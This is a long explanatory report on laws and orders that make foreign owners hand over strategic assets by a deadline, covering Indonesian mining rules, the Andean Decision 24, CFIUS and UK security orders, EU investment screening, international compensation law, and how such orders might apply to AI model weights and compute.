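# Laws and orders that require foreign owners to hand over strategic technology by a deadline

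## What a timed transfer of control involves

A timed transfer is a legal requirement that a foreign owner hand over all or a stated share of an asset to domestic owners by a set date. The order usually comes from the host country, where the asset is located or used. The home country is the one whose law governs the foreign owner or where its technology came from. Governments have required such transfers of oil fields, mines, computer makers and, in the 2020s, a social media app.

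A timed transfer most closely resembles nationalisation, in which the state itself takes the asset, generally at once. In Britain's takeover of British Steel, the nationalisation act received royal assent on 15 July 2026 and took effect the next day, according to Railway PRO's *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry*. A timed transfer leaves the foreign owner in possession for months or years, and the eventual buyer can be a private company. UNCTAD's *Taking of Property* (2000), a United Nations guide to the law on the subject, uses "nationalisation" only for takings across an industry or a whole economy and calls the taking of a single firm an expropriation, though everyday usage ignores the difference. It also lists the forced divestment of shares as an example of "creeping expropriation", the gradual erosion of an owner's rights, so the longer deadline does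 not settle a timed transfer's legal character.

A government can also stop a foreign purchase before it happens. Under a new EU regulation, which applies from January 2028, every member state must screen foreign investments in fields such as semiconductors, AI and critical infrastructure, and investors need approval before they invest. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the national authority has 45 days to decide whether a deal needs an in-depth investigation. A refusal at that stage prevents the purchase, whereas a timed transfer makes the investor give up something it already has. The distinction is less clear when authorities review a purchase after completion, because an order to undo a finished deal is hard to tell from an order to sell. The regulation allows such reviews for at least 15 months and up to five years for deals that needed no prior approval.

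In a voluntary sale the owner decides whether to sell, when and to whom. Some laws come close to this. Decision 24, a common investment code that a group of Andean countries adopted at the end of 1970, called on foreign firms to become majority-domestic within 15 years, or 20 in Bolivia and Ecuador. Tironi, in *La Decisión 24 sobre capitales extranjeros en el Grupo Andino*, insisted that the rule was a condition and involved no compulsion, because a firm that refused could keep operating, though its goods lost the reduced tariffs of the Andean common market. That is a fair description for a company selling in one country, but a manufacturer that had built its plant to supply the whole region had much less of a choice. Decision 24 belongs with the timed transfers because it set a required domestic share and a deadline, and firms that missed them lost a trade benefit.

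### The parts of an order

Indonesia's mining rules are unusually explicit about most parts of a timed transfer of control. Sriro (2024) goes through the rules article by article in *Foreign Mining Divestment Requirements*.

The rules first define the asset as any Indonesian company with foreign shareholders that holds a licence to produce minerals or coal. Companies licensed only to process or refine them are exempt.

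A transfer law also has to define who counts as foreign. In Indonesia, a mining company falls under the rules if it has even one foreign shareholder, and a private company can buy the shares only if its own capital is entirely domestic. The Andean code classed a firm as national if up to 20% of its capital was foreign, mixed if the share was more than 20% and up to 49%, and foreign above that. Tironi notes that a later amendment let a firm count as mixed with only a 30% state holding, provided the state had the decisive say in its decisions. Under the new EU screening rules, whether a European subsidiary counts as foreign depends on who ultimately owns it.

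Indonesia requires domestic owners to hold 51%, just enough for an ordinary majority, by a date that depends on the type of mine. For a simple open-pit mine, they must hold 5% within the tenth year of production and 51% within the fifteenth. This leaves room for dispute because the regulations do not define "production" well. Sriro thinks counting should start with the first real activity under the production licence, but a harsher reading starts it on the day the licence is issued. For a dormant mine, the two readings could produce deadlines years apart.

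The company offers the shares in a fixed order, first to the central government, then to regional governments, then to state-owned enterprises and finally to regionally owned ones. If all decline, private Indonesian companies can bid at auction, and the last resort is a sale on the stock exchange. The price is fair market value, which appraisers work out from expected profits over the rest of the licence, comparable market data, or both. Appraisers may count only the ore that the company can mine before the licence expires, so the price is low when few years remain. The company may not lend the buyers the purchase money.

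The last part of a timed transfer is the penalty for missing the deadline. Decision 24 relied on the loss of tariff preferences, so the importing countries enforced the deadline. Under other laws, the penalty is a fine, the loss of a licence or a ban on the product.

### Four things that can move separately

A transfer can involve four kinds of control, and an order that transfers one may leave the others unchanged.

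Shares entitle their holder to part of a company's profits and part of the proceeds if someone buys it. Votes and board seats determine who directs the company and which large decisions go ahead. Operational control is the power to run the asset from day to day, which includes hiring, setting production, and maintaining the equipment or switching it off. Technical knowledge covers designs, software and process settings, as well as people's skill in using them.

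Orlan Sensors, an invented company, has a factory in the host country and a foreign parent that owns all 1,000 of its shares. A new law requires 51% domestic ownership. The parent divides the shares into two classes, keeps 490 with one vote each, and sells 510 with a tenth of a vote each to domestic buyers. The buyers now own 51% but cast 51 of the 541 votes, or about 9%. The company's articles also let the parent name five of the seven directors, and a 15-year management contract leaves the parent's staff in charge of the factory. The sensor designs stay in the parent's laboratory at home, and Orlan pays for a licence to use them.

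The domestic owners do receive money, but less than 51% of what the company earns if the parent takes fees first. Suppose Orlan earns $100 million in a year before it pays the parent $30 million in management and licence fees. The domestic owners receive 51% of the remaining $70 million, or $35.7 million. The parent receives $34.3 million in dividends plus its fees, for a total of $64.3 million. Tironi cites considerable evidence that foreign companies used royalties, patent fees and loans from the parent to move profits abroad untaxed. The drafters of the Andean code knew about this practice, and Decision 24 regulated such payments.

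Banning unequal votes may not be enough to transfer control. Tironi points out in a footnote that a foreign investor with 49% or less can keep control if two or more domestic investors split the rest in similar portions. With three domestic holders of 17% each, the foreign owner needs the support of only one, while all three must agree to outvote it. A foreign company can also keep running operations after ownership changes. The American company Freeport continued to run Indonesia's largest copper and gold mine after the state bought a majority stake.

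Knowledge is probably the hardest of the four to transfer by decree. UNCTAD found that in many developing countries that limited foreign ownership, domestic partners often gained no expertise from their association with foreign investors.

Some laws define control by the power someone has over a company, whatever form that power takes. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks, uses the definition in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*. It covers any power to decide important matters, whether or not the holder uses it. That power can come from a majority stake, a dominant minority stake, board seats, contracts or "a special share". Some governments also hold golden shares, which are small or special shareholdings that let them veto specified decisions, such as a move abroad, while others own the company.

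Control can also change hands without a transfer of shares. GMK Center's *The UK government has nationalised British Steel* reports that the British government took operational control of British Steel's Scunthorpe plants in April 2025, more than a year before nationalisation. Jingye Group, the Chinese owner, remained the shareholder. UK Parliament's *British Steel* (2026), a ministerial statement from February of that year, reports that officials were still on site to keep production going and monitor public money. In a statement carried by AAP, Jingye said the 2025 act passed within six hours and stripped it of every right of control, management and economic benefit attached to its shares. Jingye is in a dispute over compensation, so it has reason to describe its loss in the strongest terms. Both sides agree that it kept ownership but lost operational control of the plants.

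### Three forms, and the reasons governments give

Most timed transfers take one of three forms. A step timetable, known in the older literature as "fade-out", raises the domestic share in stages over several years, as in Indonesia. A fixed-date sale order requires the owner to sell its whole stake, or reduce it to a stated share, by a single deadline. The best-known recent case is the 2024 US law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell by a set date or face a ban.

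Reversion works through a concession, which grants the right to exploit or run something for a fixed term. When the term ends, the wells, pipelines or dams pass to the state, usually without payment for most of them. The investor knows the date before spending anything and can plan to recover its money in time. An owner ordered to sell years after investing could not have planned for that deadline.

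Governments issue these orders for different reasons, which do not all require the same kind of control. One reason is revenue, for which owning shares is enough. Tironi regarded the Andean rule as essentially a way for host countries to share in the profits of foreign firms, so the fair comparison was with a tax. Another reason is development. The Andean governments wanted modern technology, and they wanted domestic capital to take part in the growth of the new common market. Colonial history also played a part. UNCTAD observes that many countries that restricted foreign ownership had lived under foreign domination in the colonial period.

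A third concern is security of supply. Jingye had planned to shut the last two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, and GMK Center explains that Britain would then have lost its ability to make primary steel, because restarting such furnaces is extremely complex and costly. The Dutch government intervened in 2025 at Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese owner, because it was concerned about the supply of chips. For security of supply, operational control matters most, and a 51% holding without it would be of little use.

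Governments fear that a foreign owner, or the state behind it, could spy through a technology or turn it off. These fears now extend to AI. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that the EU lacks computing capacity and depends on foreign providers for cloud and AI services, and that US firms dominate almost every major layer of software. Whether a transfer order could help depends on what there is to transfer.

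### Model weights, frontier models and compute

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. After training, the weights determine how the model answers a question. Reported sizes have stayed near a trillion weights for three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), although the leading laboratories no longer publish theirs. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a usable copy and suitable hardware can run the model, and copying the weights leaves the original in place.

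Many developers therefore keep their weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 45 were offered this way. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterward. American institutions contributed to 50 of the year's notable models, Chinese ones to 30 and South Korean ones to five. The companies with the most notable models were OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and China's Alibaba with 11. The index assigns models to countries by their authors' institutions, and its "notable" category includes many models besides the very best. Even so, companies from two countries hold most of the weights that another government might want.

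A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Lawyers need a more precise definition, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of a state law on large AI developers, sets the threshold at training that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Any fixed number will become outdated, and the law requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model, from Anthropic, 2.7% ahead of its nearest Chinese rival in March 2026. Models from the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025.

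Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model can occupy a great many chips for more than 100 days. Running the model takes far less compute, but the demand lasts as long as people use it. Analysts measure compute in equivalents of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, and Stanford HAI estimates the world's stock at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

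Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated than ownership of the models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and whatever those companies rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that the smuggled chips were equivalent to 660,000 H100s through 2025, roughly a third of China's total.

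OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies, so the company that owns a model's weights often doesn't own the machines that run it. The machines may also be in a country where neither company is based. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks where chips end up regardless of who owns them, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The rest, about 18%, has gone to other countries, and some of it belongs to American companies.

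## The legal power to order a transfer, and its limits

A government can usually order a foreign owner to give up an asset on its territory. Domestic law often provides this power, and where it doesn't, the legislature can generally create it. International law allows states to take foreign property, and mostly regulates why they take it, how they treat the owner and what they pay. A government that breaks these rules may owe damages, but tribunals seldom order it to return the asset.

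### Licences, concessions and ownership caps

The simplest method is to make the transfer a condition of a permit. Indonesia's 51% rule is a condition of the mining licence, which a company can lose if it refuses to sell. Officials decide whether the company has complied. The duty to sell applies for as long as the company mines, so they don't have to reopen a completed deal to enforce it. A company that disagrees can go to the administrative courts, which mainly check whether officials followed the rules.

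A concession is a contract with the state, so its terms bind the government as well as the investor. Many concessions let the investor take a dispute to arbitrators instead of the host country's courts. Governments sometimes end these contracts early anyway, as Kuwait did with an American oil company.

A foreign-ownership cap limits the foreign share of companies in a whole sector. The legislature or a ministry sets the limit and a regulator applies it. American law, for example, allows foreigners no more than 25% of an airline's voting shares. A cap that applies only to new investments does not require existing owners to transfer anything. The European Commission proposed such a cap in March 2026 for batteries, electric vehicles, solar technology and critical raw materials. According to Mondaq, foreign investors could hold at most 49% of the European company. The cap would apply to investments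 above €100 million from countries with more than 40% of the world's manufacturing capacity in the sector. The European Parliament and the Commission called further action on foreign investment in strategic sectors a priority in a joint statement attached to the Parliament's *Screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026).

A cap on foreign ownership that also applies to existing owners forces those above the limit to transfer their excess stake by a deadline. India limited foreign ownership of digital news publishers to 26%, and in November 2020 it gave companies above the limit until October 2021 to comply. Courts can check whether a regulator applied a cap correctly and, in some countries, whether the cap violates constitutional rights.

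### Reviews of foreign acquisitions

The United States relies on section 721 of the Defense Production Act. Congress enacted it in 1988, after Japan's Fujitsu had tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor from its French owner. Fujitsu withdrew, but opponents of the deal complained that the government had no legal authority to stop such purchases. According to the law firm MassPoint, the first order under section 721, in 1990, was a forced sale. President George H. W. Bush required a Chinese state-owned company to give up an American maker of aircraft parts.

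CFIUS investigates and can impose conditions, but only the President can prohibit a deal. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens national security. The President must also judge that other laws, apart from the main statute on economic emergencies, are inadequate. The Attorney General can then ask a federal court to order a sale.

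The president can order a foreign buyer to sell an American business even after the purchase is complete. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) explains that an unreported deal can stay open to review indefinitely, whereas the government generally can't reopen one that CFIUS has cleared. Small deals are not exempt. In April 2024, HieFo, a maker of photonic chips, bought a chip business from the American company EMCORE for about $3 million and did not report the purchase. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *White House Orders Divestiture Of Digital Chip Business Following CFIUS Investigation* (2026) reports that CFIUS began an investigation in 2025. In January 2026, President Trump gave HieFo 180 days to sell the business because a Chinese citizen controlled the company.

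Under the statute, courts cannot review the President's decision or findings, but they can still review the procedure. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon, and the President ordered it to sell them. The court held that the order took Ralls's property without due process. According to Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014), the government should have given Ralls at least the unclassified information behind the decision. In a 2026 enforcement suit, a lower court considered a similar complaint from a Chinese owner, Suirui, and found that it had received adequate process. This protection is narrow, because a President who discloses the evidence can make the same order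 again.

Congress can also legislate for a particular company, as it did with TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

In Britain a minister, at present the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, decides whether to order a transfer. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* applies when someone gains control of a company or an asset. *Economic Security and the NSIA 2021* (Scott, 2026) notes that assets include source code and algorithms, and that the Act covers buyers of any nationality, including British buyers. If the minister is satisfied that an acquisition creates a security risk, the minister can make a "final order" requiring whatever he or she reasonably considers necessary and proportionate. Many orders require only internal safeguards, but some require a sale. The government reviewed more than 1,000 acquisitions in the year to March 2025 and made 17 final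 orders.

According to the law firm Michelmores, the government can reopen an unreported deal for up to five years if the buyer had no duty to report it, or for six months once the government learns of the deal. If the buyer needed approval and did not get it, the acquisition is void, although the minister can validate it later.

An owner has 28 days to challenge a final order in court. CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation* lists the possible grounds as illegality, unfair procedure, irrationality and breach of human rights. Judges have so far deferred heavily to ministers. In late 2024 the government ordered a company set up by funds backed by the Chinese state to sell its stake in FTDI, which designs chips for USB connections. Scott reports that the High Court found the relevant paragraphs of the order "largely formulaic, uninformative", but upheld the order because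 other documents showed the minister had considered the reasons properly.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026), each member state's authority decides whether to allow a foreign investment. Other member states can comment and the Commission can issue an opinion, which the authority must consider but need not follow. If an investor needed approval and failed to seek it in time, the authority has at least 24 months after the deal is completed to undo it. The parties have a right to present their case before the authority decides and to an effective remedy in court afterward. The regulation does not cover deals completed before it starts to apply, though national laws may.

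EU law also limits the reasons a government can give for restricting investment. The government must show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. In the *Xella* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected Hungary's decision to block the sale of a quarry to a company with a Bermudan parent. Hungary had argued that local builders needed a secure supply of gravel, sand and clay.

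The regulation's drafters warned that intervening after a deal is completed would be ineffective if the foreign investor had already gained irreversible access to sensitive information or critical technology. Even if an authority reverses the share purchase, the buyer keeps what it has learned.

An office under China's economic planning agency runs the country's foreign investment reviews, which the agency and the commerce ministry lead jointly. The review rules, in force since January 2021, cover investments with military significance and those that give foreigners control in fields such as energy and key technologies. If a prohibited investment has already gone ahead, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets within a set period and restore the situation that existed before the investment. The rules set no general time limit for reopening a deal. China's Foreign Investment Law makes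 review decisions final, which lawyers generally understand to rule out court appeals.

All of these systems apply only when there is a transaction, which leaves gaps. Section 721 covers takeovers proposed or pending after 23 August 1988, and the British Act covers acquisitions from 12 November 2020 onward. A foreign company that builds a new laboratory generally falls outside section 721, while the EU regulation lets each member state decide how to treat such investments. A government may therefore need a different law to make a long-established owner sell.

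### The Dutch emergency law

Any Dutch minister can use the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to keep goods available in preparation for an emergency. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, a minister can order a company to preserve goods, keep them where they are or avoid using them up. The Act does not depend on a transaction. Nexperia's Chinese parent, Wingtech, had owned the chipmaker since 2019, and the minister did not need to reopen that purchase or find fault with it.

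On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economic affairs minister prohibited Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year. He believed its chief executive was improperly moving production capacity, money and technology to a foreign company that the chief executive owned. The government described this as the first use of the Act since 1952. It suspended the order on 19 November after talks with China.

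The order froze the company but did not transfer it. The Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam, took control from the owner, Wingtech, in separate proceedings that Nexperia's other directors had started under Dutch company law. It suspended the chief executive and placed all but one of the shares with an administrator. The Dutch government says it was not responsible for those measures. The order and the court case were still connected, because the court's concerns included Nexperia's failure to keep commitments it had made to the government. Dutch administrative law normally lets a company object to a ministerial order and then appeal to a court. Wingtech is also pursuing a claim against the Netherlands.

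### The international rule on taking property

Customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, allows expropriation only if it serves a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and comes with compensation. Tribunals usually accept a government's view of the public purpose. Due process generally means reasonable notice, a hearing and a chance to have an impartial body review the decision.

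The ban on discrimination is harder to apply, because timed transfers by definition single out foreigners. A government can defend treating them differently if doing so is rationally connected to the law's purpose, such as reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. Retaliation against one country is much harder to justify. Libya nationalised BP's oil interests in 1971 in protest at British policy in the Persian Gulf, and an arbitrator later held that the nationalisation was arbitrary and discriminatory.

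Governments have argued most about compensation. In 1938 the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, told Mexico that international law required "prompt, adequate and effective" payment for American-owned farmland it had expropriated. This means payment without undue delay, at market value, and in money the owner can take out of the country and spend. Mexico replied that foreigners could claim no better treatment than its own citizens received.

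The UN General Assembly looked for a compromise in Resolution 1803, which it adopted in 1962 by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. The resolution recognises a state's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources. It allows expropriation for reasons of public utility, security or national interest, provided the owner receives "appropriate compensation" under domestic and international law. The United States took "appropriate" to mean compensation under Hull's formula, while many newly independent countries took it to mean less. The resolution also says that governments must observe foreign investment agreements in good faith.

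In 1974 developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to adopt the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which left disputes over compensation mainly to the law and courts of the expropriating country. Most richer countries voted against it or abstained. Assembly resolutions do not in themselves bind states, and arbitrators have generally given more weight to Resolution 1803 because both richer and developing countries supported it.

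Investment treaties have since settled the argument for many investors. Most adopt Hull's formula or something close to it, and many let investors bring claims directly against the host country. A country that breaks the rules may have to pay even more. In *ADC v. Hungary* (2006), a tribunal found that Hungary had unlawfully taken over the foreign investors' business at Budapest airport. It awarded them the value of the business on the date of the award, which was higher than its value on the date of the taking.

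### Less than market value in Europe

If no investment treaty applies, a foreign owner in Europe may have to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives weaker protection. The Convention normally requires a payment reasonably related to the property's value, but governments can pay less than the full market price if they have a good enough public reason.

In December 2022 a British minister ordered LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, to sell the broadband provider Upp. The government feared that Russia could put pressure on the founders and, through them, gain access to customer data or disrupt the network. LetterOne had bought a dormant company for £100 in January 2021 and turned it into Upp. According to the Court of Appeal's *L1T FM Holdings Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025), an official had told LetterOne before the purchase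 that she "could not imagine" the minister calling it in for review. LetterOne had invested £143.7 million by the time Virgin Media O2 bought Upp in September 2023. It argued that bidders had offered less than Upp was worth because they knew LetterOne had to sell.

LetterOne wanted the difference between the sale price and the fair market value. Its lawyers accepted that full payment would defeat the purpose of some takings, such as those meant to redistribute wealth, but said that a security order works equally well if the owner receives full value. The Court of Appeal disagreed, saying that LetterOne had sold on the open market, chosen the buyer and kept the proceeds, and that Parliament had created no compensation scheme. It added that no decision of the European Court of Human Rights required more.

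They also worried that a long valuation could delay the removal of a security risk. That argument isn't convincing, because a court could settle the value after the sale. Scott observes that everyone involved seems to accept that compensation would not have harmed national security. The Act allows financial assistance, but the annual reports published so far record no such payments. The UK Supreme Court heard LetterOne's appeal, *R (on the application of L1T FM Holdings UK Limited and another)* (2026), on 10 November 2026 but had not given judgment by early December.

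### Promises not to change a contract

Investors who fear a change in the law often ask for a stabilisation clause, in which the government promises not to change or cancel the contract. The best-known test of such a promise is *Kuwait v. Aminoil*, an arbitration decided in 1982.

In 1948 the ruler of Kuwait gave the American Independent Oil Company, or Aminoil, a 60-year oil concession. He promised not to annul it by legislation or administrative action, and neither party could alter the terms alone. Over the following decades Kuwait demanded a growing share of the revenue, and Aminoil accepted several changes. In 1977, after negotiations over further payments failed, Kuwait ended the concession by decree and took over the company's assets.

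The tribunal held that the nationalisation was lawful. The clause did not mention nationalisation, and the majority would not read such a serious restriction on a state's powers into general words, especially a restriction lasting 60 years. They said a state could give up the right to nationalise, but only expressly and for a relatively limited time. They also thought the later changes had weakened the original promise. One arbitrator, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, disagreed on this point. He found it hard to see what a promise not to annul the contract could mean if the government was free to take everything.

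Aminoil still had a right to payment. Kuwait proposed to pay the book value of the assets, while the company wanted the profits it could have earned until 2008. The tribunal chose an approach between the two and considered the reasonable rate of return that Aminoil could legitimately have expected. It valued the company's interests at about $206 million and deducted about $123 million that Aminoil owed Kuwait. Interest and an allowance for inflation raised the remaining $83 million to almost $180 million.

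Some tribunals have been stricter with governments. In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), a sole arbitrator held that Libya's nationalisation broke a stabilisation clause and ordered the government to perform the contract. But Libya kept the concessions and settled by providing about $152 million worth of crude oil.

An investor that wants a contract to protect it from a forced sale by a deadline should have the contract name forced sales and limit the promise of protection to a definite period. Even if the clause doesn't prevent the sale, it can affect the amount of compensation because it helps show what the investor could reasonably expect.

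### How far a security defence reaches

Many investment treaties have an exception for essential security. How the exception applies depends heavily on its wording, as two arbitrations over the same cancelled contract in India show.

In 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease satellite capacity to Devas, a company that planned to offer broadband and multimedia services. The Indian government cancelled the deal in 2011, saying it needed the radio spectrum for defence, railways and other public uses. Devas's Mauritian shareholders and Germany's Deutsche Telekom, which had invested through a Singapore subsidiary, brought separate claims against India.

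The treaty with Mauritius protected any action "directed to" essential security interests. In 2016 a majority of the Mauritian investors' tribunal accepted India's security defence for 60% of the spectrum, the part it attributed to military and paramilitary needs. It held that India had expropriated the remaining 40% unlawfully. The treaty with Germany allowed measures only "to the extent necessary" for essential security. Deutsche Telekom's tribunal rejected the defence entirely in 2017 because India had not shown that the cancellation was necessary. The tribunals later awarded the Mauritian investors about $111 million and Deutsche Telekom about $93 million, before interest.

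A successful defence can remove the treaty duty to pay, so a lot of money depended on the wording. India ran into difficulty because it had combined military needs with civilian ones. A host country that orders a transfer for both security and industrial policy would face the same problem. Other treaties protect measures that a state itself "considers necessary", which gives the government far more discretion, although many lawyers think it must still act in good faith.

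### Trade rules and investment treaties

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules leave governments largely free to decide who may own a mine or a factory, but they are stricter about services. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a government that has promised market access in a service sector may not limit foreign shareholding there unless it listed the limit in its commitments. A new 49% cap on foreign shareholding in computing services could therefore breach the agreement in a country that promised full access, but not in one that made no promise. A government can withdraw a commitment, but it must negotiate compensation with affected countries, usually better access to another part of its market.

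The WTO has no general ban on making investors share technology, but when China joined in 2001 it agreed not to make the approval of investments depend on technology transfer. In 2018 the EU brought a complaint that Chinese rules forced foreign companies to give up technology. The following year, China repealed some of the disputed provisions and adopted a law that forbids officials to compel transfers by administrative means. Other countries mainly risk breaching WTO rules through the conditions they attach to a demand for technology. For example, requiring the investor to buy local components can breach the rules on goods.

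WTO members can invoke exceptions for public order and essential security, and the new EU regulation requires member states to comply with the conditions of both. In a 2019 case about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit traffic, a WTO panel held that it could check whether an international emergency existed. It found that one did and ruled for Russia. An owner cannot bring a WTO case itself, and winning one brings no damages for past losses. Since December 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, so a government that loses can sometimes block a ruling by appealing it.

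Investment treaties are more of a threat to a timed transfer. The North American Free Trade Agreement, in force from 1994 to 2020, barred a member government from requiring a minimum domestic shareholding in a company owned by an investor from another member country, from forcing such an investor to sell because of its nationality, and from demanding that an investor transfer technology. Governments listed exceptions for sensitive sectors. Many older treaties have no such explicit bans, so an investor would have to argue that the transfer was an expropriation, unfair treatment or discrimination against foreigners.

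### Whether long notice makes a transfer lawful

A long deadline looks fairer than a sudden seizure, and it sometimes matters legally. An investor who accepted the deadline in a licence or concession has no obvious claim to income after it. Notice also gives the owner time to find a buyer and to challenge the order in court, which helps a government show that it followed due process.

The case is different if the government imposes the duty on someone who has already invested. Suppose a factory will earn its owner $10 million a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth $100 million. If the government announces today that it will take the factory in ten years without payment, the owner loses about $39 million in present value. With 20 years' notice, the loss is about $15 million. Longer notice reduces the loss but does not compensate the owner for the rest. This case fits UNCTAD's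 description of forced divestment as a possible form of creeping expropriation well.

The LetterOne case shows how little notice a government may need to apply a law to deals made before it took effect. The British Act reached back to the day after the government introduced the bill in Parliament, which was justified partly on the theory that the public had fair warning by then. The courts treated whether LetterOne should receive the market value as a separate question.

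A government can't easily wait out its treaty obligations either. Many investment treaties contain a sunset clause that protects existing investments for 10 to 20 years after the treaty ends. A country that withdrew from such a treaty and, on the same day, announced a transfer due in ten years could still face claims when the deadline arrived.

Long notice can make compensation harder to calculate. Treaties commonly value an asset just before the taking or before news of it became public, so that the threat does not lower the price. With a ten-year timetable, those dates could be a decade apart. If the announcement cuts the asset's value, the owner will want a valuation from before the news, and the government will prefer the price on the day of the sale.

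## Timetables that raise domestic ownership in steps

Under a step timetable, a foreign owner gives up its majority stake in stages, often over ten years or more. Governments have tried this in Andean industry, Gulf oil and Indonesian mining. The Andean countries abandoned their timetables, the Gulf states had moved ahead of theirs within two years, and Indonesia keeps revising its own.

A timetable can start on a single calendar date for every company or on the day each company begins production. A single date is easier to check, but starting at production gives every investor the same time to earn back its money. With early steps, officials can see which owners are complying while there is still time to deal with the rest. Domestic buyers can also raise the money gradually, which matters in a country with few large investors.

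A foreign owner's control doesn't fall in proportion to its shares. If a simple majority of votes decides everything, an owner that has gone from 100% to 55% can still outvote everyone else, and it loses that power only at the last step. Before that step, the domestic shareholders may have paid for 45% of a company whose manager they can't replace.

A company can reach its target by selling existing shares or by issuing new ones. If a foreign parent owns all of a company worth $100 million and sells 51% of the shares, domestic buyers pay the parent $51 million and the company receives nothing. If the company issues new shares instead, domestic investors have to put in about $104 million to own 51%, because their money raises the company's value to $204 million. The parent keeps shares worth $100 million, and the company has about twice as much capital. Tironi expected many foreign companies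 in the Andes to issue new shares, since a company that wanted to export to neighbouring countries would need money to expand anyway. A mine with a fixed amount of ore may have no use for the extra capital.

### The Andean schedule

Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru were building a common market when they agreed on a foreign investment code at the end of 1970. The code, the Comisión del Acuerdo de Cartagena's *Decision 24* (1970), gave foreign companies already in the region three years to sign a conversion agreement with their host government. Companies that arrived from 1971 onward followed a separate schedule. In 1987 the member countries replaced both schedules with a slower one.

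| Companies covered | First domestic share | After one third of the period | After two thirds | 51% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing, in Colombia, Chile and Peru | 15% after 3 years | No set share | 45% | 15 years |
| Existing, in Bolivia and Ecuador | 15% after 3 years | No set share | 45% | 20 years |
| New, in Colombia, Chile and Peru | 15% when production starts | 30% | 45% | 15 years |
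| New, in Bolivia and Ecuador | 5% three years after production starts | 10% | 35% | 20 years |
| 1987 rules, in Colombia, Peru and Venezuela | 15% three years after signing | 30% | 45% | 30 years |
| 1987 rules, in Bolivia and Ecuador | 5% five years after signing | 10% | 35% | 37 years |

A new company in Colombia that took the full 15 years therefore had to be 30% domestically owned after five years and 45% after ten. Bolivia and Ecuador had lower early requirements, but domestic investors there had to acquire another 16% of the shares in the last third of the period.

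Besides providing for the sale of shares, each agreement had to bring domestic investors gradually into the company's technical, financial, administrative and commercial management. A company with 51% domestic capital still counted as foreign if the national authority judged that its management did not reflect that share. The fictional company Orlan Sensors, with its low-vote shares and long management contract, would probably have failed this test. The host state had the right of first refusal on the shares, and sellers had the right to take the proceeds abroad after tax.

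Tironi describes conversion as voluntary, which fits existing companies better than new ones, because every new foreign company had to commit to selling. An existing or new company that broke its agreement lost its certificates of origin, the documents that entitled its goods to the common market's lower tariffs.

The code exempted companies that sold at least 80% of their output outside the region, though their goods were also excluded from the lower tariffs. During the code's first decade, governments could grant foreign companies mining and oil concessions of up to 20 years without a conversion duty. The code set its strictest deadline for foreign owners in domestic transport, advertising, broadcasting, newspapers and domestic trade, who had to put at least 80% of their shares up for sale to domestic investors within three years. Foreign banks had to do the same if they wanted to keep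 taking local deposits. A government could set aside any of these sector rules if it saw special circumstances, which made the three-year deadline one of the easiest in the code to avoid.

### How the members applied it

Most members began to apply the code in June 1971. Colombia had legal problems at home and did not apply it fully until 1973, the year Venezuela adopted it. Peru went further than the code required, with laws that made companies sell shares to their workers or form joint ventures with the state.

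Chile's military government, which took power in September 1973, hoped to escape parts of the code. By late 1975 it had agreed to respect the main provisions, but it left the pact in 1976. Tironi attributes the departure partly to the Council of the Americas, a lobby for US investors, which he says set out to exploit Chile's differences with its partners. He adds that nobody had yet studied the council's role carefully. The government's commitment to free markets also gave it reasons to leave.

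In February 1971 the council had warned that the code would discourage new direct investment and in many cases end it. Tironi checked this warning against the figures available five years later. In Colombia, annual foreign investment in manufacturing rose from an average of $12.7 million in 1968–70 to $22 million in 1971–73. Foreign investment in all sectors averaged $34.5 million a year in 1971–73 and about $60 million a year in 1974 and 1975, according to preliminary figures. The book value of American manufacturing investment in the group, excluding Venezuela, grew by about $14 million a year in 1967–70 and by about $46 million a year in 1971–74.

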